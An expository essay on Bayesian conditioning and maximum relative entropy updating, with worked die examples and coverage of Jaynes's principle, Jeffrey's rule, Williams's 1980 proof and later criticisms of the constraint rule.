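# Bayesian updating and maximum relative entropy: what their equivalence shows about rational belief revision

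## Probability, conditioning and relative entropy: the terms of the question

Bayesian updating and maximum relative entropy are two ways of revising probabilities in light of new information. When a person learns that an event has occurred, such as a die landing odd, Bayesian updating discards every possibility that conflicts with it. Maximum relative entropy starts with a condition that the new probabilities must meet and picks the distribution closest to the old probabilities that meets it. Bayesian updating goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, while maximum relative entropy grew out of physics and information theory in the mid-twentieth century. The two methods give the same answer when the condition is that some event is certain. Philosophers, statisticians and physicists disagree about what this shows, and in particular whether it reveals a single general rule for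 revising beliefs.

### Degrees of belief and conditioning

The probabilities at issue are degrees of belief, or credences. Someone who gives probability 1/6 to rolling a six is reporting how strongly she expects it, and another person may reasonably give a different probability for the same roll. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin uses the name Probabilism for the requirement that credences behave as probabilities. No credence may be negative, the credences in all the possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

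The best-known defence of this demand is about betting. Suppose a person assigns probability 0.6 to a die landing odd and 0.5 to it landing even. She will therefore pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the die lands odd and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it lands even. She pays $110 for the pair and collects $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Lin records two worries about the argument. The first is that a confident person who hates gambling may sensibly refuse the bets. The second is that losing money seems to be a practical reason for a rule about belief, when we wanted a reason related to truth.

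A person's prior is the set of probabilities she holds before receiving a piece of information, and her posterior is the set she holds afterwards. Conditioning is one way of getting from prior to posterior. When she learns for certain that E is true, then for every proposition A she replaces P(A) with P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). This sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with E to zero and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1. If she learns that a fair die landed odd, for example, the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 become zero. Faces 1, 3 and 5 had a total probability of 1/2, so each doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The probability of "at most three" rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because two of its three faces are odd.

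The common factor leaves the ratios among the surviving possibilities unchanged, so a person who thought 1 twice as likely as 5 before the news still thinks so after it. Lin regards this preservation of ratios as the essence of conditioning. Intuitively, evidence that is equally true in two possibilities gives no ground for favouring one over the other.

### Bayes' theorem and Bayes' rule

The name "Bayes" covers two things of quite different standing. Take a drawer with two dice in it, one fair and one trick die with an odd number on every face. A person draws one without looking and gives each die probability 1/2. Before throwing it, she gives an odd result probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Bayes' theorem then yields her probability for the trick die on the supposition of an odd throw:

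P(trick given odd) = P(trick) × P(odd given trick) / P(odd) = (1/2 × 1) / (3/4) = 2/3.

Every number in that line is a probability she holds now. The theorem comes from writing the probability of "trick and odd" as a product in two ways, so it holds whether or not she throws the die. If she throws it and learns that it landed odd, Bayes' rule is the instruction to make 2/3 her new probability for the trick die. In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) distinguish the theorem from the rule by labelling each probability "old" or "new". Every term in the theorem is old, so it involves no change in belief. The rule sets a new probability equal to an old conditional one, and they stress that this requires a further assumption.

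The philosopher of science Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms of probability constrain the probabilities a person holds at one time, but not how those probabilities should change over time. Suppose someone believes a die is fair, learns that it landed odd, and moves to probabilities of 1/2 for 1 and 1/4 each for 3 and 5. Her old and new probabilities each obey the axioms, so a bookmaker who looks at either set alone can find no Dutch book in it. If she has made a mistake, as most people feel she has, showing it requires a principle beyond the axioms. The philosopher Brian Skyrms concedes that the classical betting arguments do not settle how to move from one coherent set of probabilities to another. The arguments that try to settle this use bets spread over time or the expected accuracy of beliefs.

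Caticha and Giffin find the rule "extremely reasonable", since it keeps the old beliefs that fit the data and discards those the data have falsified. They still think it worth checking against something more basic, which they take to be relative entropy.

### Entropy and relative entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, defined it in 1948 for the study of communication:

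H(P) = − Σ P(x) log P(x),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities and a term with probability zero counts as zero. With natural logarithms, a fair die has six terms of (1/6) log 6, so its entropy is log 6, about 1.79. After conditioning on "odd" the entropy is log 3, about 1.10, and a die whose face is already certain has entropy 0. No distribution over six faces has a higher entropy than the uniform one.

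Shannon required such a measure to change smoothly with the probabilities, to grow with the number of equally likely possibilities, and to be the same whether a choice is made in one step or in stages. The die illustrates the last requirement. Sorting its faces into "even", "1 or 3" and "5" gives a three-way choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its entropy is about 1.01. Choosing between odd and even first has entropy 0.69. In the half of cases that come out odd, the remaining choice between "1 or 3" and "5" has probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and its entropy is 0.64. Adding half of 0.64 to 0.69 gives 1.01 again. Shannon proved that only his formula meets all three requirements, up to a choice of unit, though he justified the definition more by its usefulness than by this theorem.

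Relative entropy compares two distributions over the same possibilities:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

Relative entropy is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it for the statistical problem of telling two populations apart. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists other names for it, including "directed divergence" and "information for discrimination".

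For a small case, compare a fair die with a loaded one that lands odd nine times in ten, so that each odd face has probability 0.3 and each even face 1/30. On the odd faces the loaded die has 1.8 times the fair probability, and on the even faces a fifth of it. So

D(loaded, fair) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Swapping the two gives

D(fair, loaded) = 0.5 log (1/1.8) + 0.5 log 5 ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

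The ratios in one sum are the reciprocals of those in the other, but the weights differ because each average uses the probabilities of the distribution listed first. The dice differ most on the even faces, which together have a weight of 0.1 in one sum and 0.5 in the other. Relative entropy is therefore not symmetric, so "distance" is a loose word for it.

Relative entropy is sometimes finite in only one direction. Let P be the die after conditioning on "odd" and Q the fair die. D(P, Q) is the sum of three terms of (1/3) log 2, which is log 2, or about 0.693. D(Q, P) requires dividing by zero on every even face. Statlect's *Kullback Leibler divergence*, a page of an online statistics textbook, gives the general condition, which is that one distribution's possibilities are a strict part of the other's. The order also matters for updating, because minimum relative entropy updating chooses the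 posterior with the smallest D(posterior, prior). With the arguments reversed, the value would be infinite for every candidate that makes "odd" certain, so the method could not choose among them.

If the prior is uniform over six faces, the definition simplifies to D(P, uniform) = log 6 − H(P). For the loaded die this gives 1.792 − 1.424 = 0.368, as before. Minimising relative entropy from a uniform prior is therefore the same as maximising Shannon entropy, which is the maximum entropy principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

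Writers differ on the sign of relative entropy. Caticha and Giffin put a minus sign in front of the formula, call the result entropy, and maximise it, because they want to rank distributions by preference, with a higher number for a better one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* also reserves "relative entropy" for the negative quantity, while many other writers use that name for D itself. So "maximum relative entropy" and "minimum relative entropy" name the same procedure. With the minus sign, the conditioned die has a relative entropy of −0.693 against the fair one, and the best posterior is the one whose value is closest to zero.

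### The forms information can take

"Information is whatever constrains our beliefs", Caticha and Giffin write, and they mean it literally. A piece of information is a constraint, that is, a condition that the posterior must satisfy. Four forms come up again and again. Writing p1 to p6 for the posterior probabilities of the six faces, they look like this:

| Form | News about the die | Constraint on the posterior |
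|---|---|---|
| An event | It landed odd | p1 + p3 + p5 = 1 |
| New probabilities for the cells of a partition | A glimpse in bad light leaves "odd" at 0.9 and "even" at 0.1 | p1 + p3 + p5 = 0.9 |
| A conditional probability | If it landed odd, the chance of a five is 1/2 | p5 = 1/2 × (p1 + p3 + p5) |
| An expectation | The mean is 4.5 | p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5 + 6p6 = 4.5 |

(A partition is a division of the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out, as "odd" and "even" do here.)

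Of these four kinds of news, conditioning applies directly only to the event, because it needs a set of faces to keep and a set to discard. The other three rule out no faces. For example, a mean of 4.5 is compatible with every face of the die. One can try to turn such news into an event by enlarging the set of possibilities, for instance to include long runs of throws or the act of receiving the message, but that changes the original problem.

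The philosopher Richard Jeffrey extended conditioning to the case of a partition. Jeffrey's rule keeps the probabilities conditional on each cell and reweights the cells. After the glimpse in bad light, each odd face has probability 0.3 and each even face 1/30, the same as for the loaded die in the earlier calculation. If the glimpse had made "odd" certain, Jeffrey's rule would have reduced to conditioning. List, Bradley and Dietrich also discuss Adams revision, a rule for a person who learns a new conditional probability of one event given another. Minimum relative entropy updating needs no separate rule for each case, because all four constraints are linear equations in the posterior probabilities, and each fixes an average. Learning that the face is odd, for example, fixes at 1 the average of a score that is 1 for odd faces and 0 for even ones. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*,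 which shares its title with a later paper by Caticha and Giffin, describe Jeffrey's rule as a generalisation of conditioning and minimum relative entropy as a generalisation of Jeffrey's rule.

Learning that E is true differs from being told E, so conditioning on E can give the wrong answer even when E is an event. Suppose a friend sees the die and will announce "at most three" whenever that is true, "odd" if only that is true, and otherwise nothing. She says "odd". Conditioning on the die having landed odd gives 1/3 to each odd face. But had the die shown 1 or 3 she would have said "at most three", so it must show 5. The listener should have conditioned on the friend's saying "odd", not just on the die being odd. Lin's statement of the rule covers this case by requiring that E exhaust the evidence the person has just received, which here includes the friend's having chosen that remark over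 another. Grünwald and Halpern trace the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door he knows to hide a goat, to the same mistake. The rule that determines what a source says in which circumstances is called its protocol, and a description of the die alone leaves it out.

### Two claims

If you learn directly, rather than through a friend, that a fair die landed odd, conditioning gives each odd face probability 1/3, and the relative entropy from the prior is 0.693. The earlier posterior, with 1/2 on face 1 and 1/4 each on faces 3 and 5, also gives "odd" probability 1, but its relative entropy is 0.752. Putting all the probability on face 1 raises it to log 6, or 1.792. Of all distributions that give "odd" probability 1, the conditioned one has the lowest relative entropy from the prior. The same holds for any prior and any event to which that prior gives positive probability.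 Caticha and Giffin credit the result to a 1980 paper by P. M. Williams.

The claim that Bayesian updating and maximum relative entropy agree is mathematical, and nobody in the debate disputes it. A separate claim is that a rational person must revise her beliefs by one of these methods. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, attributes a claim of this sort to Williams, namely that minimising relative information is the correct general principle for changing probabilities. Caticha and Giffin likewise present their method as the unique general theory of inductive inference.

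The agreement does not establish the requirement, because relative entropy is not the only measure that agrees with conditioning. Minimizing the sum of (P − Q)²/Q, where P is the posterior and Q the prior, also gives each odd face a probability of 1/3 when "odd" is certain. But the two measures give different results when the constraint is that the mean is 4.5. Minimizing relative entropy then gives a six a probability of 0.35, while minimizing the squared measure gives 0.31. Someone who accepts conditioning for events still needs a reason to prefer one measure over the other.

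Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, considers cases in which updating by maximum entropy and conditioning give different results, and counts the difference against conditioning. Jeffrey objected to the philosopher Clark Glymour's definition of a Bayesian as someone who updates by conditioning. His reason was that experience can change a person's probabilities without making her certain of any event she could condition on.

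## Jaynes's maximum entropy principle and its two inputs, 1957 to 1968

Constraints on an average, such as "the mean is 4.5", came into the subject from physics. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but physicists can treat its average energy as fixed. Physicists since J. Willard Gibbs had calculated heat capacities by giving each possible state of the gas a probability that falls off exponentially with its energy. Gibbs gave no clear reason why this was the right distribution. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, offered a reason that had nothing to do with gases. According to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes had found Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and thought it the most important by any scientist since the Dirac equation.

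To apply the maximum entropy principle, a person writes down the conditions her information places on the probabilities, then adopts the distribution with the highest Shannon entropy among those that meet them. If she chose one with lower entropy, she would be showing confidence that her information does not support. Jaynes called the maximum entropy distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If the only condition is an average energy, the result is Gibbs's formula. Jaynes also held that the rules of statistical mechanics did not depend on experimental confirmation, since even a failed prediction had been the best estimate available from the information.

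### The exponential solution

Number the possibilities i = 1 to n, and suppose that a quantity with value f_i in possibility i must have mean F. The task is to maximise −Σ p_i log p_i while keeping Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i f_i = F. Lagrange's method removes the side conditions by adding each of them to the thing being maximised, with a multiplier of its own (α and λ):

L = − Σ p_i log p_i + α (Σ p_i − 1) + λ (Σ p_i f_i − F).

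At the maximum the derivative of L with respect to every p_i is zero:

− log p_i − 1 + α + λ f_i = 0, so p_i = e^(α−1) × e^(λ f_i).

The factor e^(α−1) is the same for every possibility and only serves to make the probabilities add up to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives

p_i = e^(λ f_i) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(λ f_i).

The mean F then fixes the one remaining unknown, λ.

Relative entropy gives a quick proof that p maximizes entropy, which a zero derivative alone does not guarantee. Let r be any other distribution with mean F. Since log p_i = λ f_i − log Z, the average of log p_i is λF − log Z under both r and p, so D(r, p) = H(p) − H(r). Relative entropy is positive unless r and p are the same, so r has lower entropy than p.

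For the die, f_i is the number on the face. With x standing for e^λ, the probabilities are proportional to x, x², x³ and so on up to x⁶, and a mean of 4.5 requires

3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0.

The only positive solution is about 1.449, so each face is about 1.449 times as probable as the face numbered one lower. The probabilities of 1 to 6 are about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. Their entropy is 1.614, compared with 1.792 for a fair die. Putting half the probability on 4 and half on 5 would also satisfy the constraint, but it would make a six impossible, and a mean of 4.5 is no reason to believe that.

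Each additional average adds a term to the exponent. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, observed that redundant information then has no effect. If someone with a uniform distribution learns that the mean is 3.5, as they already expected, λ is zero and the distribution stays the same. If the averages contradict each other, the equations have no solution, which Jaynes thought was appropriate.

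In his 1968 paper, Jaynes also defended the principle by counting. There are 6^M possible sequences of M throws, and M!/(m1! m2! … m6!) of them contain m1 ones, m2 twos and so on. For large M, the logarithm of this number, divided by M, approaches the entropy of the frequencies. Among all the frequencies that average 4.5, the ones above can therefore arise in the most ways. In a thousand throws, they can arise in tens of millions of times as many sequences as the frequencies that minimise the sum of (P − Q)²/Q. Jaynes doubted that any alternative to Shannon's formula could match this and his other results, and he expected a rigorous proof. Several people have since offered one, though Uffink argued in 1995 that such proofs assume more than consistency requires.

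Jaynes claimed only that the counting makes the maximum entropy frequencies overwhelmingly the most likely if the person's information includes every constraint at work in the experiment. If they fail to appear, she has learned that a constraint is missing. Around 1900, for example, Gibbs's method gave the wrong heat capacities, and the missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, as quantum theory holds. This is a good reason to use maximum entropy in a laboratory, where one can repeat the experiment and look for what was left out. It is less help to someone who knows only that the mean is 4.5 and must bet on the next throw, because she cannot check that her information is complete.

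### The starting distribution

The counting argument also treats every sequence of throws as equally likely to begin with. Maximum entropy always relies on such an assumption, because its answer depends on which possibilities a person lists.

Suppose a die game pays nothing for a one, $1 for anything from two to five, and $2 for a six, and the only other information is that the average payout is $1.30. Maximising entropy over the six faces gives a six probability 0.36, but maximising it over the three payouts gives 0.49, even though the information is the same. With no constraint the gap is wider, because a six has probability 1/6 if the possibilities are the six faces and 1/2 if they are "six" and "not six".

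In 1968 Jaynes thought the principle might have settled the problem of priors for discrete possibilities, and he saw the remaining ambiguity as a difficulty about continuous quantities. The payout game suggests that the ambiguity also arises with discrete possibilities. Listing the six faces rather than the three payouts is sensible because the faces are physically alike and the payouts are not, but this choice draws on knowledge of dice that the person had before she maximised entropy.

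The choice matters most when the possibilities are whole runs of throws. If a die is thrown ten times and only odd or even is recorded, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and maximum entropy over them gives each a probability of 1/1024. Alternatively, each of the eleven possible totals of odd throws, from none to ten, can be given probability 1/11, divided equally among the sequences with that total. Suppose the first nine throws all land odd. On the first assignment, "nine odd, then odd" and "nine odd, then even" have the same probability, so the tenth throw is odd with probability 1/2. The same is true after any other nine results. On the second assignment, ten odd throws have probability 1/11, but nine odd followed by an even have only 1/110, because the total of nine is shared among ten sequences. The probability that the tenth throw is odd is therefore 10/11.

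The second assignment, which makes all totals equally likely, gives Laplace's rule of succession. After r odd results in n throws, the probability that the next is odd is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so a person who starts from this assignment learns from experience. If she starts from equally likely sequences instead, her probability for the next throw stays the same however many throws she sees.

Jaynes derived a version of the first assignment, with independent trials, by maximising entropy over all 2^n sequences given only the expected number of successes. He counted the independence in the principle's favour, because information about single trials gives no reason to assume that the trials are correlated. But a person can learn from past trials only if she treats them as correlated with future ones. In his later textbook Jaynes called a reasoner with equally likely sequences a "poorly informed robot".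 One could just as well call it opinionated, because it is certain from the start that no trial carries information about another.

The possible values of a continuous quantity cannot be listed and given equal probabilities, and a uniform distribution over them depends on how the quantity is described. Let θ be the chance that a loaded die lands odd. A uniform distribution over θ from 0 to 1 gives probability 1/2 to "θ is below 1/2". One could equally describe the die by θ², the chance of two odd throws in a row, but a uniform distribution over θ² gives "θ is below 1/2" a probability of only 1/4. Replacing the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral, −∫ p log p, does not help, because the integral also changes with the description.

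Jaynes instead began with a discrete grid and let its points become ever denser. The limit is

H = − ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx,

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. A change of description alters p and m by the same factor, so the ratio survives and the answer no longer depends on the description. It does depend on m, which mathematicians call a reference measure. If a person knows only the range of x, the formula makes her distribution proportional to m, which means that m already is the prior of someone who knows nothing else.

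Jaynes used symmetry to find m. He required that a person with the same prior information in two problems assign the same prior probabilities in both. For example, two observers might count random events that happen at an unknown rate s, using clocks that run at different speeds. If both are wholly ignorant of the time scale, they have the same prior information and must use the same prior f, even though the rate on one clock is q times the rate on the other. This requires f(s) = q f(qs) for every q, and only f proportional to 1/s satisfies it.

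To find a prior for a chance of success θ, Jaynes imagined a large population with conflicting beliefs about a single trial, and gave everyone the same new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. Jaynes defined complete ignorance as the state in which such evidence leaves the spread of beliefs across the population unchanged. The prior must then be flat in the log odds, which makes it proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is Haldane's prior. Jaeger later gave a different invariance argument for its counterpart with more than two outcomes in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*.

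Someone who starts from Haldane's prior and sees r odd results in n throws, with at least one odd and one even, expects the next throw to be odd with probability r/n. But if all the throws so far were odd, even if there was only one, she puts practically all her probability on the die always landing odd. Jaynes saw this as a virtue, because a chemist who watches one sample of an unknown compound dissolve in water concludes that the compound is soluble, whereas Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. The same inference would be silly for a die, because anyone can see that it has even faces. Jaynes's answer was that one success and one failure turn Haldane's prior into the uniform distribution over θ, so Laplace's assumption suits a person who already knows that both results are possible.

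This is a reasonable way to choose between the two priors, but it makes the choice depend on what the person knows about the object in question. Symmetry does not always determine the prior either, because Jaynes's method leaves part of it undetermined when she is ignorant of a quantity's scale but not its location. In each case she also has to judge which changes turn her problem into an equivalent one.

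### What changes with relative entropy

In Jaynes's continuous formula, m already occupies the place of the prior in relative entropy. Minimum relative entropy updating lets any prior q take that place, for discrete possibilities as well. The derivation goes through as before, and the solution becomes

p_i = q_i e^(λ f_i) / Z, where Z = Σ q_i e^(λ f_i).

The constraint still contributes an exponential factor, which now multiplies the prior. Suppose one person has a uniform prior, and another gives "odd" a probability of 0.9 after a glimpse in bad light. Both then accept that the mean is 4.5.

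| Face | Uniform prior | Posterior with mean 4.5 | Prior after the glimpse | Posterior with mean 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.300 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.300 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.602 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.347 | 0.033 | 0.124 |

The first person thinks a six the likeliest result. The second thinks a five almost five times as likely as a six.

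Relative entropy also removes the inconsistency in the payout game. A person who lists three payouts and gives them prior probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 arrives at 0.36 for a six, the same as the person who lists faces. But she can no longer get those prior probabilities from the method. Jaynes's 1957 principle was supposed to take a person from information to probabilities, whereas minimum relative entropy takes her from one set of probabilities to another. A commenter in the forum thread *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, who wrote a doctoral thesis on a related topic, similarly complains that Jaynes's version does not escape the subjectivity of choosing a prior. The complaint seems right to the extent that someone has to choose the list of possibilities, which amounts to choosing a prior.

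### From an average to an expectation

Besides a prior, the method needs a constraint. In Jaynes's die problem, the 4.5 is the average of past throws, and the task is to assign probabilities to the next throw. The past average constrains those probabilities only after an extra step.

Jaynes limited the principle to what he called testable information, meaning information for which there is a procedure to decide whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. One of his examples is the mean of a quantity in previous measurements. He applied this to impurity atoms in a crystal. X-ray experiments had shown that a certain function of the atom's position averaged 0.3 in many previous instances, and Jaynes required the distribution for future instances to have an expectation of 0.3. But a past average is logically compatible with any distribution for the next atom, so it is testable in Jaynes's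 sense only with the added rule that expectations must equal past averages.

Uffink (1996) examined this step in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*. He pointed out that in practice people have data, and need a constraint rule to turn the data into a condition on probabilities. The usual rule sets expectations equal to averages in the data. Uffink argued that Jaynes's justification for this rule is unsatisfactory, and that other constraint rules give very different probabilities from the same data.

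The problem is clearest in small samples. Suppose the die has been thrown twice and the average was 4.5. The throws must have been a 3 and a 6, or a 4 and a 5. Under the usual rule, the probability of a six on the next throw is 0.347, the same as if the average had come from a million throws. The six-faced version of Laplace's rule instead assigns probability (m + 1)/(n + 6) to a face that has come up m times in n throws. Someone who applies it knowing only the average of the two throws gives a six probability 0.1875 and expects a mean of 3.75. After a thousand throws averaging 4.5, she expects a mean of 4.49. The usual rule approximates her results well only when there is a lot of data.

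Jaynes knew that sample averages are uncertain. According to *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), he considered three ways to deal with this: ignore the uncertainty, build it into the method, or add a constraint on the variance. He dismissed the second as ad hoc, but the 2005 paper argues that the laws of probability require it and that the other two are untenable. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) numerically compares maximum entropy with ordinary probability theory on fifteen dice problems, partly to find out when it is appropriate to set an expectation equal to an average.

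Defenders of the method have mostly accepted the distinction and drawn a different lesson from it. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, agrees that "sample averages are not expected values" and attributes the wrong answers to misuse. He separates two questions that the usual rule runs together, namely whether the average of a particular quantity is relevant to the problem and whether its value is known. In physics the typical situation, he says, is that one knows the average energy to be relevant without knowing its value. One should then maximise entropy with the value left open, which gives the exponential family with λ unknown, and estimate λ from the data by Bayes' rule. With the exponential written as e^(λf), the most probable λ satisfies

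expected value of f = sample average of f + (1/n) × d log p(λ)/dλ,

where p(λ) is the prior for λ and n the number of observations. The correction shrinks as n grows, so the usual rule holds for large samples. As an illustration, take a bell-shaped prior for the die's λ, centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.2. Ten throws averaging 4.5 then give an expected value of about 4.03, and a thousand give 4.49.

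Caticha holds that maximum entropy gives no answer when a person has only data and no reason to think one average more relevant than another. Anyone who knows the throws of a die also knows the average of their squares, their cubes and every other function of them, and nothing singles out the plain average. Using all these averages would give bad results, because five are enough to fix the six probabilities, and the "posterior" would then equal the observed frequencies. After a 3 and a 6, it would assign probability 1/2 to each of those faces and 0 to the other four.

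Caticha's reply protects the method from Uffink's examples, but it gives entropy a smaller role. All learning from data happens through conditioning, and entropy determines the shape of the distribution once someone has decided which average matters. Foley and Scharfenaker give a similar account in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024), where observations enter through the likelihood, while information about expected values restricts the prior, either exactly or within some tolerance.

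Instead of using an expectation as a constraint, a person could treat "the past throws averaged 4.5" as an event in the space of sequences. She would start from a prior over sequences, discard those with a different average, and calculate the probabilities for the next throw. But her probabilities for a single throw do not determine a prior over sequences. If she thinks the throws are independent and fair, she still gives every face 1/6 on the next throw. Jaynes's counting argument does not change this, because it applies to a throw picked at random from the past ones, not to the next throw. Such a throw would have nearly the maximum entropy probabilities, because most sequences with that average have nearly those frequencies.

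If her prior does allow learning, she gets close to the maximum entropy answer without reaching it. Take a die with three faces numbered 0, 1 and 2, and let the average over a very long run be 1.5. Maximum entropy gives the faces probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Suppose instead that she begins with a uniform distribution over all possible triples of chances and conditions on the long-run average. The chance of a 0 can then be anything from 0 to 1/4, and the chance of a 2 is always 1/2 more, which fixes the chance of a 1. Averaging over the triples that remain gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. A different prior over the triples would give different numbers, and Friedman and Shimony proved in 1971 that conditioning on the expectation as an event reproduces maximum entropy only under a very peculiar prior.

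The constraint can also be read in a way that removes the conflict. "The mean is 4.5" can describe the person's own state of mind. Her probabilities for the next throw must then give an expected value of 4.5. Conditioning cannot use this constraint, because it is not a proposition about the die, so only maximum entropy applies. But she must have got the number from somewhere. If it came from past throws, it is hard to see how they could have made her sure of the average without giving her any other information about the die. If a friend who knows how the die is weighted told her, she has learned something about the die, and the three-sided calculation applies. Uffink concluded that the choice of constraint rule is crucial to the debate over whether maximum entropy and conditioning conflict.

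## Conditioning shown to minimise relative entropy, 1965 to 1982

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey described a person who examines a piece of cloth by candlelight and concludes that it is probably green but might be blue or even violet. Her probabilities for the colours have changed, but she is certain of none of them, so she has no event to condition on. Even if she is certain of how the cloth looked to her, she could condition on that only if she had a prior probability for exactly that visual impression, and hardly anyone has one. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell gave a similar case in 1982. A record of someone reading Shakespeare is about to play, and a listener knows that the reader is either Olivier or Gielgud. The voice will shift her probabilities, but she cannot list beforehand the sounds she might hear.

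Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities of the colours as given and works out what they imply for everything else. In his online text *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, the example is a pathologist who looks at a tumour under a microscope. Afterwards she gives islet cell carcinoma probability 1/3, ductal cell carcinoma 1/6 and a benign tumour 1/2. The patient's chance of surviving five years is 0.4 with islet cell carcinoma, 0.6 with ductal cell carcinoma and 0.9 with a benign tumour, and nothing on the slide alters these figures. Her new probability that the patient survives is therefore

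0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/2 ≈ 0.683.

Her old probabilities for the three diagnoses do not appear in the sum. In general, if Q is the prior, the cells of the partition are E1 to En, and their new probabilities are q1 to qn, the new probability of any proposition H is

q1 Q(H given E1) + q2 Q(H given E2) + … + qn Q(H given En).

If the probabilities conditional on each cell stay the same, the axioms of probability imply this formula. Jeffrey called that condition rigidity, and he did not think it always held. Even ordinary conditioning needs it, because conditioning on an event is equivalent to becoming certain of it while keeping the probabilities conditional on it. Someone who draws a jelly bean from a bag may know that half the green ones are lime and half are mint. She sees that hers is green, but she also sees the shade, and among beans of that shade mint is twice as common as lime.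 She is now certain that the bean is green, but her probability for mint should be 2/3, not 1/2. If a reliable source had told her only that the bean was green, 1/2 would have been right.

### Williams's proof

In *Bayesian Conditionalization and the Principle of Minimum Information* (1980), P. M. Williams derived conditioning from the principle of minimising relative entropy. The proof relies on the fact that relative entropy is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. With t = Q(x)/P(x), this gives

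−D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log [Q(x)/P(x)] ≤ Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x) − 1] ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the possibilities to which P gives positive probability. Both signs become equalities only if P and Q are the same.

Suppose a person with prior Q learns that E is true. Let P be any posterior with P(E) = 1, and let Q_E be the prior conditioned on E. The proof has four steps.

1. Since P gives probability zero to everything outside E, only possibilities inside E contribute to D(P, Q).
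2. For each of these, Q_E(x) = Q(x)/Q(E), so Q(x) = Q(E) × Q_E(x).
3. Hence log [P(x)/Q(x)] = log [P(x)/Q_E(x)] − log Q(E), and averaging under P gives D(P, Q) = D(P, Q_E) − log Q(E).
4. The term −log Q(E) is the same for every candidate P. The term D(P, Q_E) is zero if P is Q_E and positive otherwise, so Q_E is the only minimum.

When a fair die is known to have landed odd, −log Q(E) is log 2, or 0.693, which matches the relative entropy calculated directly for the conditioned die. The rival posterior, with probability 1/2 on face 1 and 1/4 each on faces 3 and 5, has relative entropy 0.059 from the conditioned die, and adding 0.693 gives the 0.752 found before. The relative entropy of the conditioned die from the prior depends only on how improbable the evidence was under the prior. It is log (6/5), about 0.18, if we learn that the die did not land on six, and log 6, about 1.79, if we learn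 that it did.

Jeffrey's rule follows in the same way. A possibility x in cell Ek has posterior probability qk × P(x given Ek) and prior probability Q(Ek) × Q(x given Ek). The logarithm of their ratio splits into two parts, and so does its average:

D(P, Q) = Σ qk log [qk / Q(Ek)] + Σ qk D(P given Ek, Q given Ek).

The experience has already fixed every number in the first sum. The second sum is zero when the person keeps her probabilities conditional on each cell, and positive otherwise, so Jeffrey's posterior minimises the relative entropy. After the glimpse in bad light, the first sum is 0.368, the relative entropy of the loaded die with respect to a fair one. In his textbook, Jaynes dismissed Jeffrey's rule as "ad hockery", but the rule follows from the relative entropy version of his own principle.

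Van Fraassen used the same split for expectation constraints. If a quantity is constant within each cell, a constraint on its mean restricts only the probabilities of the cells, so one can minimise relative entropy over the cells alone and keep the old proportions inside each. This is why the person who listed three payouts in the payout game got the same answer as the person who listed six faces once both used relative entropy.

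### What the derivation takes for granted

The proof yields rigidity whether or not it is justified in a given case. For the jelly bean, the constraint "green has probability 1" gives mint a probability of 1/2, although the person who saw the shade should say 2/3. A defender of relative entropy can correctly reply that the constraint omits something she learned, but to notice the omission she has to make the judgement that Jeffrey asked for.

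Diaconis and Zabell called minimising a distance without that judgement "mechanical updating". Carl Wagner takes up the complaint in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) and adds an argument he considers decisive against treating Jeffrey's rule as a special case of relative entropy minimisation. Jeffrey's rule extends naturally to evidence about overlapping sets, and that extension need not minimise relative entropy.

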